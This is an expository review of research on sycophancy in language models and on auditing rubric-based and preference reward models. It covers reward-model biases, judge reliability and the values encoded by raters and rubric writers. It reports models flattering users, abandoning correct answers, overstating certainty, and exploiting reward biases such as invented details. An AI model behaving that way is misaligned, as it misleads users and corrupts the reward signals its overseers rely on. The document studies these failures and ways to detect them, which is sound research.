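Policies may also be sycophantic before they are trained on a preference reward. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three families of small open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. It used factual, opinion and social tests. The factual test recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure. The opinion test recorded how often it sided with the user's stated views, where 50 percent is neutral. The social test covered advice and moral conflicts, and recorded how often the model validated users, avoided direct guidance or accepted their framing.

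| Test and model | Text prediction only (%) | After instruction fine-tuning (%) | After preference training (%) | Final model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Factual, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Factual, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
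| Opinion, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On the social test, most of the increase came earlier, when the models learned to imitate example answers. The largest increase after that stage was on the opinion test, where OLMo 3 rose from 81.8 to 93.5 percent during the reinforcement learning that followed preference training. That result comes from one model, and its cause is unknown.

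These results don't rule out preference data as a cause of sycophancy. The three developers used DPO or a similar method on fixed pairs, which optimizes a reward less heavily than long reinforcement learning does. In all three families, the preferred answers expressed sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones, judging by the models' internal activity. Larger models already trained on preferences wrote many of the example answers used in instruction fine-tuning, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sycophancy may have come from those answers.

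*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that sycophancy tests that count changed answers conflate how far a user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its original answer. The same small push will switch a model that gives its answer a probability of 55 percent, but not one at 95 percent. Post-training changes how firmly the model holds its answers much more than how far a claim moves it, so the count can fall while the model remains as easy to push as before.

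### How sycophancy could enter a rubric reward

A rubric protects well against sycophancy when its writer knows the right answer. If a user suggests the wrong date for a battle and the rubric requires the right one, an answer that agrees with the user loses the point regardless of its tone, and the judge doesn't need to recognize the sycophancy.

The protection weakens when no reference answer exists, as with feedback on a poem or advice about a quarrel. A criterion such as "acknowledges the user's feelings" is reasonable in itself, but it rewards validation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* includes 20 rubrics that each emphasize a randomly chosen value, such as analytical thoroughness. None of them mentions sycophancy, and the paper warns that it may still arise when the judge gives too much weight to the chosen value. A model that writes a rubric from the prompt alone may also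 adopt the user's mistake. If the user asks how long to take antibiotics for flu, the rubric could require the answer to state the length of the course, even though antibiotics don't treat flu.

Developers can add criteria against flattery. The list for Kimi K2 has a general criterion for a neutral, task-focused tone, without excessive praise for the user or commentary on the conversation. It also has two strict rules: an answer must not begin by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good or how it fulfils the request. The second rule covers the kind of self-evaluation that He and colleagues found in their early training runs.

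These criteria concern the manner of an answer. "You're right, the earth is 6,000 years old" contains no compliment to the question and no self-justification, so it breaks neither strict rule. The judge could penalize agreement with a false belief only under some other criterion or through its general sense of quality.

Moonshot also acknowledges in its report that the framework may have the side effect of favouring answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. The report attributes this to rules that penalize disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and to the judge's preference for a single clear answer when the user asks for a recommendation. As a result, Kimi K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty. Neither strict rule, as printed, forbids hedging, so the judge may apply them more broadly than their wording requires. A policy trained this way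 could become less flattering but more misleading, since users have more trouble spotting a mistake when the answer expresses no doubt. The appendix listing the criteria reports no measurement of either effect.

The judge can introduce sycophancy whatever the criteria are. *Reward Engine* (2026) notes that model judges are sensitive to how an answer is presented and to the order of the answers. Kimi K2's judge learned to judge from preference datasets, according to the account of its training, so it could reintroduce raters' tastes. Policies lost the most quality when Wang and colleagues planted a bonus for self-praise in a judge, but their experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary judges have this weakness. There is still little direct evidence that judges mark a specific criterion as met because an answer sounds confident or flatters the user.

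### Measuring and penalizing sycophancy with a rubric

Gaebler and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how much a model judge itself favors sycophancy. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items and used 89 of them. Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored candidate answers on these items and also ranked the same answers using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted weights to the items so that the weighted sum of the scores reproduced each model's rankings.

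An ordinary judge that reads one answer can't tell whether it would have been different without the user's opinion. To detect sycophancy, the grader therefore also read fresh answers to the same prompt with that opinion removed, and scored how much the substance had changed.

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the sycophancy weight fitted to Gemma's rankings as a judge was positive, so the reward model rewarded sycophantic answers. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Unlike in an ordinary preference reward model, the unwanted incentive was visible as the weight on a named item, and the researchers could change it.

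They replaced it with penalties of increasing size. For each prompt, they selected the candidate answer with the highest reward and trained the model to imitate it. They then asked the trained model to rate a text from 1 to 5, once when the user claimed to like it and once when the user claimed to dislike it. Larger penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also narrowed for arguments, although the models had trained only on poems and mathematical solutions. Some gap remained even with large penalties, partly because grading errors still let some sycophantic answers through.

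In this method, the policy never generates new answers in response to the reward, so it has little chance to exploit the grader's errors. The method therefore can't show whether a policy trained in a long reinforcement learning run would stop being sycophantic or learn a form of sycophancy that the grader misses.

No known controlled study trains the same policy on a rubric reward and on a preference reward and then compares how sycophantic the results are. The checklist experiment trained such policies, but none of its five benchmarks tests sycophancy. The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Gaebler and colleagues, on gender bias. They had a model recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, and altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical choice. They then fitted both ordinary neural reward models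 and rubric-based ones to the same labels. As the bias in the labels grew, policies trained with the neural rewards made more stereotypical recommendations, both for jobs and for films, which were not part of the training. Policies trained with the rubric rewards hardly changed.

The rubric resisted this bias because one item measured whether the model treated men and women differently, but no item recorded the direction of the difference, so the formula could not directly reward stereotypes. Sycophancy is harder to guard against because the rubric had an item for it, and fitting the formula to biased labels could give that item a positive weight, as happened with Gemma's rankings. Gaebler and colleagues therefore fitted a second version that does not allow positive weights on undesirable behaviour. Deleting the item instead would not be safe, because the formula could still reward agreement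 through items that tend to accompany it, such as a warm tone.

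## What can be read, checked and edited in each reward

Gaebler and colleagues could see that their reward favoured sycophancy because the incentive appeared as a positive weight on a named item. Supporters of rubrics expect written criteria in general to make incentives visible in the same way. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of scores on individual criteria and calls this "interpretable, controllable, and multi-dimensional".

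That description combines several claims, and only some of them may be true of a particular reward. People might be able to read what a reward favours, trace a score to its reasons, predict what training on the reward will produce, and change one part without affecting the rest. Each ability needs its own test, for both rubrics and preference reward models.

### Reading what is rewarded

Nobody can read a preference reward model directly, since it consists of millions or billions of numerical weights. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method from OpenAI for putting its preferences into words. The method, ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), searches for a rubric that makes a judge choose between answers as the reward model does. The judge is a reasoning model that stays the same throughout the search. For two answers y₁ and y₂ to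 a prompt x, ARGO minimizes the average of

KL( RM(y₁ > y₂ | x) ‖ judge(y₁ > y₂ | x, rubric) )

Here the KL divergence compares two estimates of the chance that y₁ is better. If the reward model's estimate is 0.8 and the judge's is 0.6, the divergence is 0.09. If the judge's estimate is 0.2 instead, the divergence is 0.83. Contradicting the reward model on a near tie adds almost nothing to the divergence, so the search concentrates on pairs where the reward model clearly favors one response.

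Another language model, the writer, produces the candidate rubrics and is trained with reinforcement learning to write better ones. In each round, the writer samples several rubrics, the judge applies each one to the training pairs, and ARGO scores each rubric by how closely the judge's results agree with the reward model's. ARGO then updates the writer and rewrites its prompt to include feedback on that round's rubrics.

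Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models. One was trained on comparisons by people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users (Population A), and the other on comparisons by experts who knew OpenAI's policies better (Population B). The two groups also compared different answers to different prompts, so differences between the rubrics don't reflect taste alone.

The rubric for Population A ranked relevance and concrete deliverables, such as code or lists, above accuracy, and described deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". According to the rubric, the reward model also seemed to score answers higher when they accepted the user's premise and confidently confirmed their view, and it might penalize a refusal to guess. The rubric for Population B rewarded exact answers with few extras, factual accuracy, and refusals of under 60 words. It penalized false claims of having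 done something, such as sending an email. A third reward model, trained on comparisons of web pages, scored a page higher for its stronger layout even though its buttons were broken.

A developer could act on these warnings before training a policy, but they describe the reward model only approximately. For Population A, the judge agreed with the reward model on about 76 percent of held-out pairs. When the search used the users' own choices instead of the reward model's scores, accuracy was about 64 percent. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in individual choices. They don't specify whether the 64 percent measures agreement with the reward model or with the users. If it measures agreement with the users, part of the gap is noise that no rubric could predict.

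At 76 percent agreement, the judge disagrees with the reward model on about one pair in four, compared with one in two for random guessing. The extracted rubric therefore describes a related but different reward. The disagreements may be harmless near ties, or they may come from a consistent preference that the rubric missed, which a policy trained on the original reward model could exploit. The average also doesn't show how well the two agree on the best answers, which matter most late in training. A capable judge would probably agree with the reward model fairly often without any rubric, so the rubric can't account for the whole 76 percent.

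The search also made the rubrics less explicit. Early rubrics for Population B had rules that capped the total score after a serious fault, and later ones gave percentage weights to each category. The last and most accurate group dropped most of these rules and left the judge to combine the criteria, so a reader can see the criteria but not how much each one counts.

Other methods describe the preference data instead of the finished model. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a set of comparisons into a short list of principles. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the difference between two answers with a few active features, in this case about four out of 32. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates its effect on people's choices between answers of equal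 length. On data from LMArena, a public site where users vote on answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19.

Across seven datasets, the readable features achieved an average of 67 percent of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. The remaining third comes from signal in the reward model that the descriptions don't capture.

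A rubric's criteria are already in words, so they need no such extraction, but there can be too many to read. *RubricHub* (2026), whose rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues used, recommends 3 to 25 criteria per rubric. With one rubric per prompt, a set of 100,000 prompts would have between 300,000 and 2.5 million criteria. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take between about 830 and 6,900 hours. When a model writes the rubrics and nobody reads them, the training target goes unchecked by people, even though it is written in words.

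Someone reading a rubric also has to work out independently which requirements it lacks. In an example from *RubricArmor*, a model-written rubric checks only whether the answer names the right capital, so an answer that does so but adds a false statement still earns full reward. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised judges' accuracy by an average of 27 percent on 1,147 difficult pairs.

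### Tracing a score to its reasons

Some tools trace a preference model's score to parts of the network. The final layer computes the score from an internal state that is, apart from some rescaling, the sum of the network components' contributions. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses this to divide a score among the components, but a layer's share of the score doesn't give a person a reason they can assess. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) gets closer by building the reward model on sparse features and having GPT-4o label them. One label refers to privacy, respect and responsible communication. The labels can be wrong because they are GPT-4o's interpretations of the texts that activate each feature.

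Editing the answers is a stricter test of an explanation. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to read two scored answers and name the behaviours that explain the difference in score. They then add each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward.

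Across three reward models, only 38 to 48 percent of the trained explainers' reasons passed both parts of the test, compared with 35 to 38 percent for GPT-4o without this training. The trained explainers predicted the preferred answer with 82 to 92 percent accuracy, so a reason can fit the reward model's choice well without being the cause of the score. Some failures may also come from the edits, since it is hard to change one behaviour in a text without changing anything else.

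With a rubric and explicit aggregation, readers can see from the verdicts and weights exactly which criteria an answer lost points on. They can't see this with implicit aggregation. In both cases, the judge's interpretation of a criterion is as hard to inspect as a preference model's score.

The verdicts vary widely in reliability. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), two of the researchers checked 664 criteria on answers from training and agreed with the judge on 89.3 percent. Goel and colleagues found much less agreement on research plans. Model judges agreed with experts on only 22 to 49 percent of the criteria the experts considered satisfied, though they agreed on 89 to 98 percent of those the experts considered violated. These judges were too strict, while the weak judge in the Scale AI experiments was too lenient, so an auditor can't correct for a judge's errors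 without first measuring which way it errs.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure meant to make rubrics clearer by rewriting the clauses on which model judges disagree. The judges then agreed with each other more often, but their agreement with people did not increase. The rewriting evidently led the judges to share one reading of each clause, but not the reading people had in mind.

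### Predicting what training will produce

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for biases in a reward model before any policy has trained on it, although knowing what a reward favours is not enough to determine what a policy will learn from it. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes features that the reward model may favour. Other models rewrite answers to add or remove each feature. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the average reward while a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it. The method keeps the most promising features, varies them and tests again.

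The researchers applied this to a Skywork reward model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. Of 17 candidate biases, 10 held up on new prompts. When users asked for political opinions, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words. When they asked about made-up events, it gave higher scores to answers with invented details, which the judge preferred only 16 percent of the time. Few people would have thought to check for triple spaces, and the search found that bias partly by luck, because one sampled answer contained a typing error and the method tried variations on it.

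Such a search finds biases that a policy could exploit, but it does not predict whether the policy will exploit them. For example, a policy that never writes triple spaces gets no extra reward from this bias. In two of the eight CHERRL runs by Wang and colleagues, the policy never exploited the planted bias.

Rubrics are hard to forecast from for a different reason. A criterion's weight doesn't determine its influence on training, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. If a criterion has weight w and a share p of the answers meet it, it adds w²·p·(1 − p) to the variance of the rewards, assuming that the verdicts are independent. Suppose the correct diagnosis is worth 5 points and 99 percent of the answers give it, while advice on follow-up is worth 2 points and half of them give it. The diagnosis adds about 0.25 to the variance and the follow-up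 advice adds 1.00. The follow-up advice therefore drives most of the learning despite its lower weight, and this balance shifts as the policy improves. Criteria that tend to be met together also act like a single criterion with a larger weight, even though the rubric lists them separately.

A rubric's criteria can together have side effects, such as longer answers, that none of them mentions, so a developer has to consider the whole list to anticipate them. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) measured the effect on length by editing a strong model's answers to HealthBench questions. Rewriting an answer to meet a whole rubric made it 23 to 46 percent longer, while rewriting it to fail the rubric cut it to between 42 and 62 percent of its original length.

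During training, a rubric's scores on individual criteria can show where the policy is improving, which a single overall score can't. In a small run described in *Autorubric* (2026), the policy's average rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The scores on individual criteria showed that style, phrasing and format had improved most, while the policy still failed some criteria on content and facts.

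### Changing one part

Developers can change a preference reward model in several ways. *SteerRM* (2026) identifies internal features that respond to formatting and suppresses them when the model scores an answer, without retraining. The method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also works during scoring, but covers only five biases chosen in advance, including length and bold text. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that length bias, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted in five strong reward models. A simple linear correction reduced some biases without lowering the quality of the reward, but did not work well on others.

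A developer can also find and name an unwanted preference in a learned reward, then correct it by changing the training data. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena users tended to vote against refusals, so they relabelled the harmful examples. They report a 37 percent gain on the safety part of RewardBench 2 with no loss of general performance.

People can also correct a preference model in words. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, ran two experiments with about 450 participants each, one on moral dilemmas and one on films. After each choice, participants saw what the model had inferred about their preferences and could correct it. The corrections improved the model's predictions of choices it had not seen. The approach may work less well for chatbots, because its readable dimensions captured only 6 percent of the variation between language model answers, compared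 with 14 to 17 percent in the other domains tested. Neither experiment involved a policy.

Editing a rubric takes seconds, but a policy trained on the edited version may change in ways the editor did not intend. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge this limit of ARGO, writing that it "remains unclear how reliably we can surgically edit criteria" and obtain better policies as a result. They call for experiments that modify an extracted rubric, train on the modified version and measure whether only the targeted behaviour changes.

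Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *RubricOpt*, although their rubric was not the reward. They trained with DPO on fixed pairs and labels, and included the rubric in the policy's input with a probability that fell to zero before training ended. After one round, the policy reviewed its own failures and proposed a change that added seven words to the clause on facts. The old clause left unclear what counted as common knowledge, and the new one accepts only "explicitly sourced common knowledge".

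Chen and colleagues then continued training from the same Qwen3-4B policy twice, once with the old clause and once with the new one. Everything else was the same, including the random seed.

| Policy | BBH | MATH-Hard | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 14.96 | 64.18 | 6.930 | 53.0 | 3.727 |
| Further training, old clause | 18.05 | 63.82 | 6.419 | 54.6 | 3.781 |
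| Further training, new clause | 17.80 | 63.72 | 6.825 | 54.5 | 3.836 |

The middle row shows that further training alone raised the score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, by 3.1 points, so the 2.8-point gain after the edit is not evidence that the edit helped. On MT-Bench, which tests conversation, the new clause avoided most of the loss that occurred with the old one. These are single runs, and the failures that prompted the edit came partly from the test items. None of the five benchmarks measures invented facts separately, so the results don't show whether the new clause had its intended effect.

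The sycophancy penalty that Gaebler and colleagues applied is still the best evidence that an edit can work as intended, although their models only imitated selected answers. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports that 94 to 98 percent of its automatic rewrites preserved a criterion's original intent, but this figure does not measure the rewrites' effect on the policy. No known study changes one criterion of a rubric reward, runs reinforcement learning with both versions and checks the targeted behaviour and the policy's other behaviour.

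### A workable audit

No known trial has tested whether auditors who see a rubric find defects sooner than auditors who see only a learned score. A rubric plausibly helps, but developers who want that benefit have to organize the checking themselves.

Readers can begin by drawing a random sample of prompts and reading the complete rubric for each. Before reading a rubric, someone who knows the subject should write down what a good answer needs, because the rubric does not show what it omits. If 300 sampled rubrics contain no serious defect, the true rate is probably below 1 percent. But a sample of that size has only a 3 percent chance of including a defect that affects one prompt in 10,000, so subjects where errors are dangerous need extra samples. The reader can then try to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. *Rubricon* (2026) automates a similar check by generating answers intended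 to satisfy the rubric and looking for faults in them. It also measures how often sample answers pass each criterion, which helps show which weights affect the reward.

Another judge, preferably from a different model family, should then recheck a sample of the judge's verdicts. The sample should include rejections as well as passes, and especially verdicts on criteria that the policy has only recently begun to satisfy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) suggests further tests that don't require knowing the correct verdict. One repeats each judgment five times, another compares verdicts under strict, neutral and permissive instructions, and a third checks whether the judge's written critique supports its verdict.

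Judges can agree and still be wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three language models repeated the wrong answer in all 83 cases where a judge called Jev was confidently wrong and every judge had given a score. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that adding votes brings diminishing returns. Experts therefore need to check some unanimous verdicts as well as the disputed ones. *BiasScope* (2026) offers an automated search for unknown biases in judges, similar to the search for biases in reward models.

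Raters who haven't seen the rubric should also compare the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's. If a stronger judge confirms that the trained policy meets more criteria but these raters prefer the starting policy's answers, the rubric probably omits something or weights it badly. If the stronger judge finds that many of the newly credited criteria aren't met, the problem is in the training judge. Where possible, the raters should be people, because a model's grading instructions work like another rubric.

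These comparisons should cover checkpoints from the whole run. Wang and colleagues found that their detection agent did best when it surveyed many checkpoints, picked out a suspicious feature and then narrowed down the point at which that feature began to spread. An agent that looked only at the first and last checkpoints could detect hacking but not determine when it had started. Most of their successful cases involved visible shortcuts such as repeated words or fixed layouts, and detecting subtler ones may require experts.

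If the audit leads to an edit, the developer should continue training from the same checkpoint twice, once with the old rubric and once with the new, as Chen and colleagues did. The test set should include the behaviour that the edit targets and exclude any prompts that informed the edit. The same comparison works for a corrected preference reward model.

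## Whose values each reward encodes

An audit can show that a reward gives higher scores to brief refusals or long disclaimers, but people still have to decide whether it should. For a preference reward model, those people are the raters, the developers who write the raters' instructions, and whoever chooses the prompts. For a rubric, they are the people who write the criteria and set the weights.

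Instructions and prompts can change a learned reward a great deal. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained reward models on comparisons published by Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful and honest answer in one half of the data and the more harmless answer in the other. The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4 percent of these prompts, compared with 3.7 percent for the model trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1 percent for a model trained on both. The choice of raters probably matters too, as the contrast between the ordinary users' and the experts' reward models in OpenAI's ARGO study suggests.

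### Averaging raters who disagree

A rater's income, experience or reading of the instructions can influence a choice, but the reward model receives only the prompt and the answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues call these unrecorded influences *hidden context*. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on preference data with hidden context ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate credit for every rival a voter ranks lower. An answer's Borda count is the average chance that a rater prefers it to another answer.

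The result follows from the loss function. Let p(a,b) be the share of raters who prefer answer a to answer b, and let r be the learned score. The loss is lowest when, for every answer a,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a,b), with both sums over all other answers b

Dividing both sides by the number of other answers gives the average win rate that the model predicts for a on the left and the actual average win rate on the right. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the answers by their actual average win rates. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any answer any score, so it only approximates real training.

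Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to someone who wants to lose weight before a wedding. Reply A sets a strict calorie target, and reply B gives general advice on food and exercise. For 80 raters, A is better by one point on some scale of benefit. The other 20 have had eating disorders, and for them A is worse by 10 points. On average, B is better by 1.2 points. But A wins 80 percent of the comparisons, so its Bradley-Terry score is higher by log 4, or about 1.39. That gap would be the same if A were worse for the minority by 1 point or by 1,000. If the starting policy writes both replies equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 writes B about once in a million answers.

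The objection can affect the reward again if the data contain other replies. Suppose there are four more. Every rater ranks them below B, but the 20 prefer them to A. A still wins 80 percent of its comparisons, but B now wins 84 percent, because it always beats four of its five rivals. B therefore gets the higher score, even though no rater has changed their mind about A or B. Which of the two scores higher depends on which other replies the developers happened to sample.

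The learned ranking matches average benefit in some cases, such as when raters' deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Another known weakness of Borda count is that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. A rater who wants B to win has a reason to mark A as worse than replies they actually like less.

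Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one score. A wide range suggests that raters disagree, and developers can train on the low end to avoid answers that some raters may reject. On the combined Anthropic data, one version of this approach preferred the harmful answer for 13.4 percent of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1 percent for the ordinary reward model. It predicted which answer raters found more helpful with 66.2 percent accuracy, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model. The method can detect disagreement, but it can't reliably measure how much is at stake for each side. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) instead learns separate rewards for groups of raters and trains the policy to serve the worst-served group as well as possible. Somebody must then decide how many groups to use and whether the worst-served group should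 always come first.

### Criteria written by physicians

HealthBench shows how values enter a rubric when experts write it. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and it contains 48,562 distinct criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A Stanford professor quoted in the article says it covers 49 languages and 26 medical specialties. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the work took 11 months.

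Clinical guidelines support much of what physicians require in such criteria, so those requirements are not a matter of taste. *Position* (2026), a critique of how developers evaluate medical AI, compares the 1,135 criteria of a later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with clinical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 criteria and contradicted 28. Another 150 covered non-medical matters such as formatting. For the remaining 76, the guidelines either did not address the matter or reported a lack of evidence or consensus. A language model did the matching and people checked it, with an estimated error rate of up to 3 percent.

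Rubric writers make value judgments mainly when they choose which facts to require and how much each one counts. HealthBench's scoring adds up weights that range from −10 to +10, so whoever set them decided how much good advice makes up for an error. *GAPS* (2025) objects that people write and weight HealthBench's criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one above another.

How to add up the points is also a choice. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, gives an answer no credit on its main score unless it meets at least 10 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met 52.1 percent of the criteria but got only 32.9 percent on that score. The threshold reflects a view that an answer covering a quarter of what a patient needs is worth nothing, whereas HealthBench can give such an answer partial credit.

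The physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case paired a model's answer with one of 34 *consensus criteria*, which apply to many conversations. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, and the physicians split on 22.5 percent of cases. They judged the criterion met in 77 percent of verdicts. Two graders giving independent verdicts at that rate would split on about 35 percent of cases, so the physicians agreed more often than chance, but not by a wide margin.

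Few of the splits came from some physicians being consistently stricter than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria for 15.8 percent, while the rest depended on the particular case or on chance. Physicians split on 28.0 percent of cases where the user had left out information or phrased the question ambiguously. They split on 13.4 percent of cases where only the medicine was uncertain, about the same as for cases with no uncertainty (13.2 percent). Clearer and more complete prompts might therefore prevent some disagreements, although missing or ambiguous information explains only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

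*RubricsTree* (2026), which takes prompts for reinforcement learning from HealthBench's consensus subset, calls these criteria "deterministic, unambiguous, and agreed upon across raters". The 22.5 percent figure contradicts that description. Physicians can agree that an emergency referral matters and still disagree about whether a particular answer made one clearly enough. The analysis covers only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether another group of physicians would have written the same criteria or given them the same weights.

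The right criteria depend partly on location. *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge how well HealthBench suits Japan. The model rated 82 percent of the conversations as usable there unchanged, but only 39 percent of the rubrics. In a more careful follow-up, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), physicians adapted 79 cases. They replaced foreign emergency numbers with Japanese ones and American blood-pressure stages with those in the Japanese guidelines. In one case, changing only the name of a cough syrup to a Japanese one would have made the rubric penalize a true statement about the Japanese syrup's ingredients.

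They then graded 18 models with the adapted rubrics and with plain translations. The models ranked in a similar order under both sets, but the verdict changed on 17.7 percent of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3 percent when the same judge graded again. These changes matter to a developer who trains on the rubrics, even if the ranking barely moves, because the policy learns from the individual verdicts. A policy trained on the translated rubrics would lose reward for some advice that is correct in Japan.

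### Criteria written by a model

Language models write most training rubrics, and their criteria may not match what people consider important. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared model-written and human-written rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. For each prompt, annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria, usually four to six, without seeing the answers. Judges then picked the better answer without a rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the annotators' rubric.

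| Judge | No rubric (%) | Own rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points over rubrics the judges wrote themselves. Extra computation didn't close the gap. With Gemini 3 Flash, sampling more model-written rubrics left accuracy at about 57 percent, while two randomly chosen human criteria per prompt gave 75.4 percent. The largest differences were on safety. In one set-up, the judge chose the preferred answer in 25.3 percent of safety pairs with its own rubrics, well below chance, and in 91.3 percent with human rubrics.

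These gaps are probably larger than they would be on ordinary data, because the researchers chose pairs that tend to mislead judges. In many pairs, the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. In Gunjal and colleagues' training experiment, clinicians' rubrics worked only slightly better than rubrics a model wrote without a reference answer.

*RubricBench* also compares individual generated criteria with human-written ones. Five rubric-generation methods recovered between 26 and 54 percent of the human criteria, and between 54 and 76 percent of the generated criteria had no human counterpart. *RubricBench* calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations, but some may be reasonable requirements that the annotators left out. Three of the methods produced an average of 13 to 15 criteria per prompt, which could hardly all match a human list of five.

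Annotators and models that write rubrics can differ in values as well as accuracy. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The annotators required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checked the calculation instead, so an answer that assumed 3 percent scored higher under it than one that asked for the rate. Some users would prefer an estimate with a stated assumption, but the benchmark counts that preference as an error because its annotators did not share it.

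A model that writes rubrics may have picked up preferences from its own training, including from the comparisons and written principles its developers used. When GPT-4o writes the medical rubrics for a Qwen policy, as it did for Gunjal and colleagues, choices made at OpenAI can influence how the Qwen model talks to patients. The raters that rubrics were supposed to replace may therefore still affect training indirectly, and nobody can tell from a rubric which criteria came from them. No known study has traced a preference from the rubric writer's training through the rubric to the policy.

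Models do much better when people have already decided what matters. For the Japanese adaptation, GPT-5.5 used web search to draft changes, with citations, to criteria that physicians had written. It did not change the weights. Specialists accepted its proposal for 80.7 percent of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4 percent from scratch. For most of the rest, they kept the translation. Hisada and colleagues conclude that the model handled routine substitutions reliably, but that changes to a rubric's structure or weights needed a specialist. The drafts may have influenced the specialists' choices, since the specialists edited existing text instead of starting afresh.

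### Who can object

*The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, repeats the common claim that rubrics are easier to inspect than reward models, but people outside a company can inspect its rubrics only if the company publishes them. Because OpenAI released the HealthBench criteria, researchers elsewhere could identify criteria that don't suit Japan, challenge the weights and measure how consistently physicians applied the criteria. Outsiders can also study published comparisons, but they have to argue from patterns in thousands of choices because there are no written criteria to amend.

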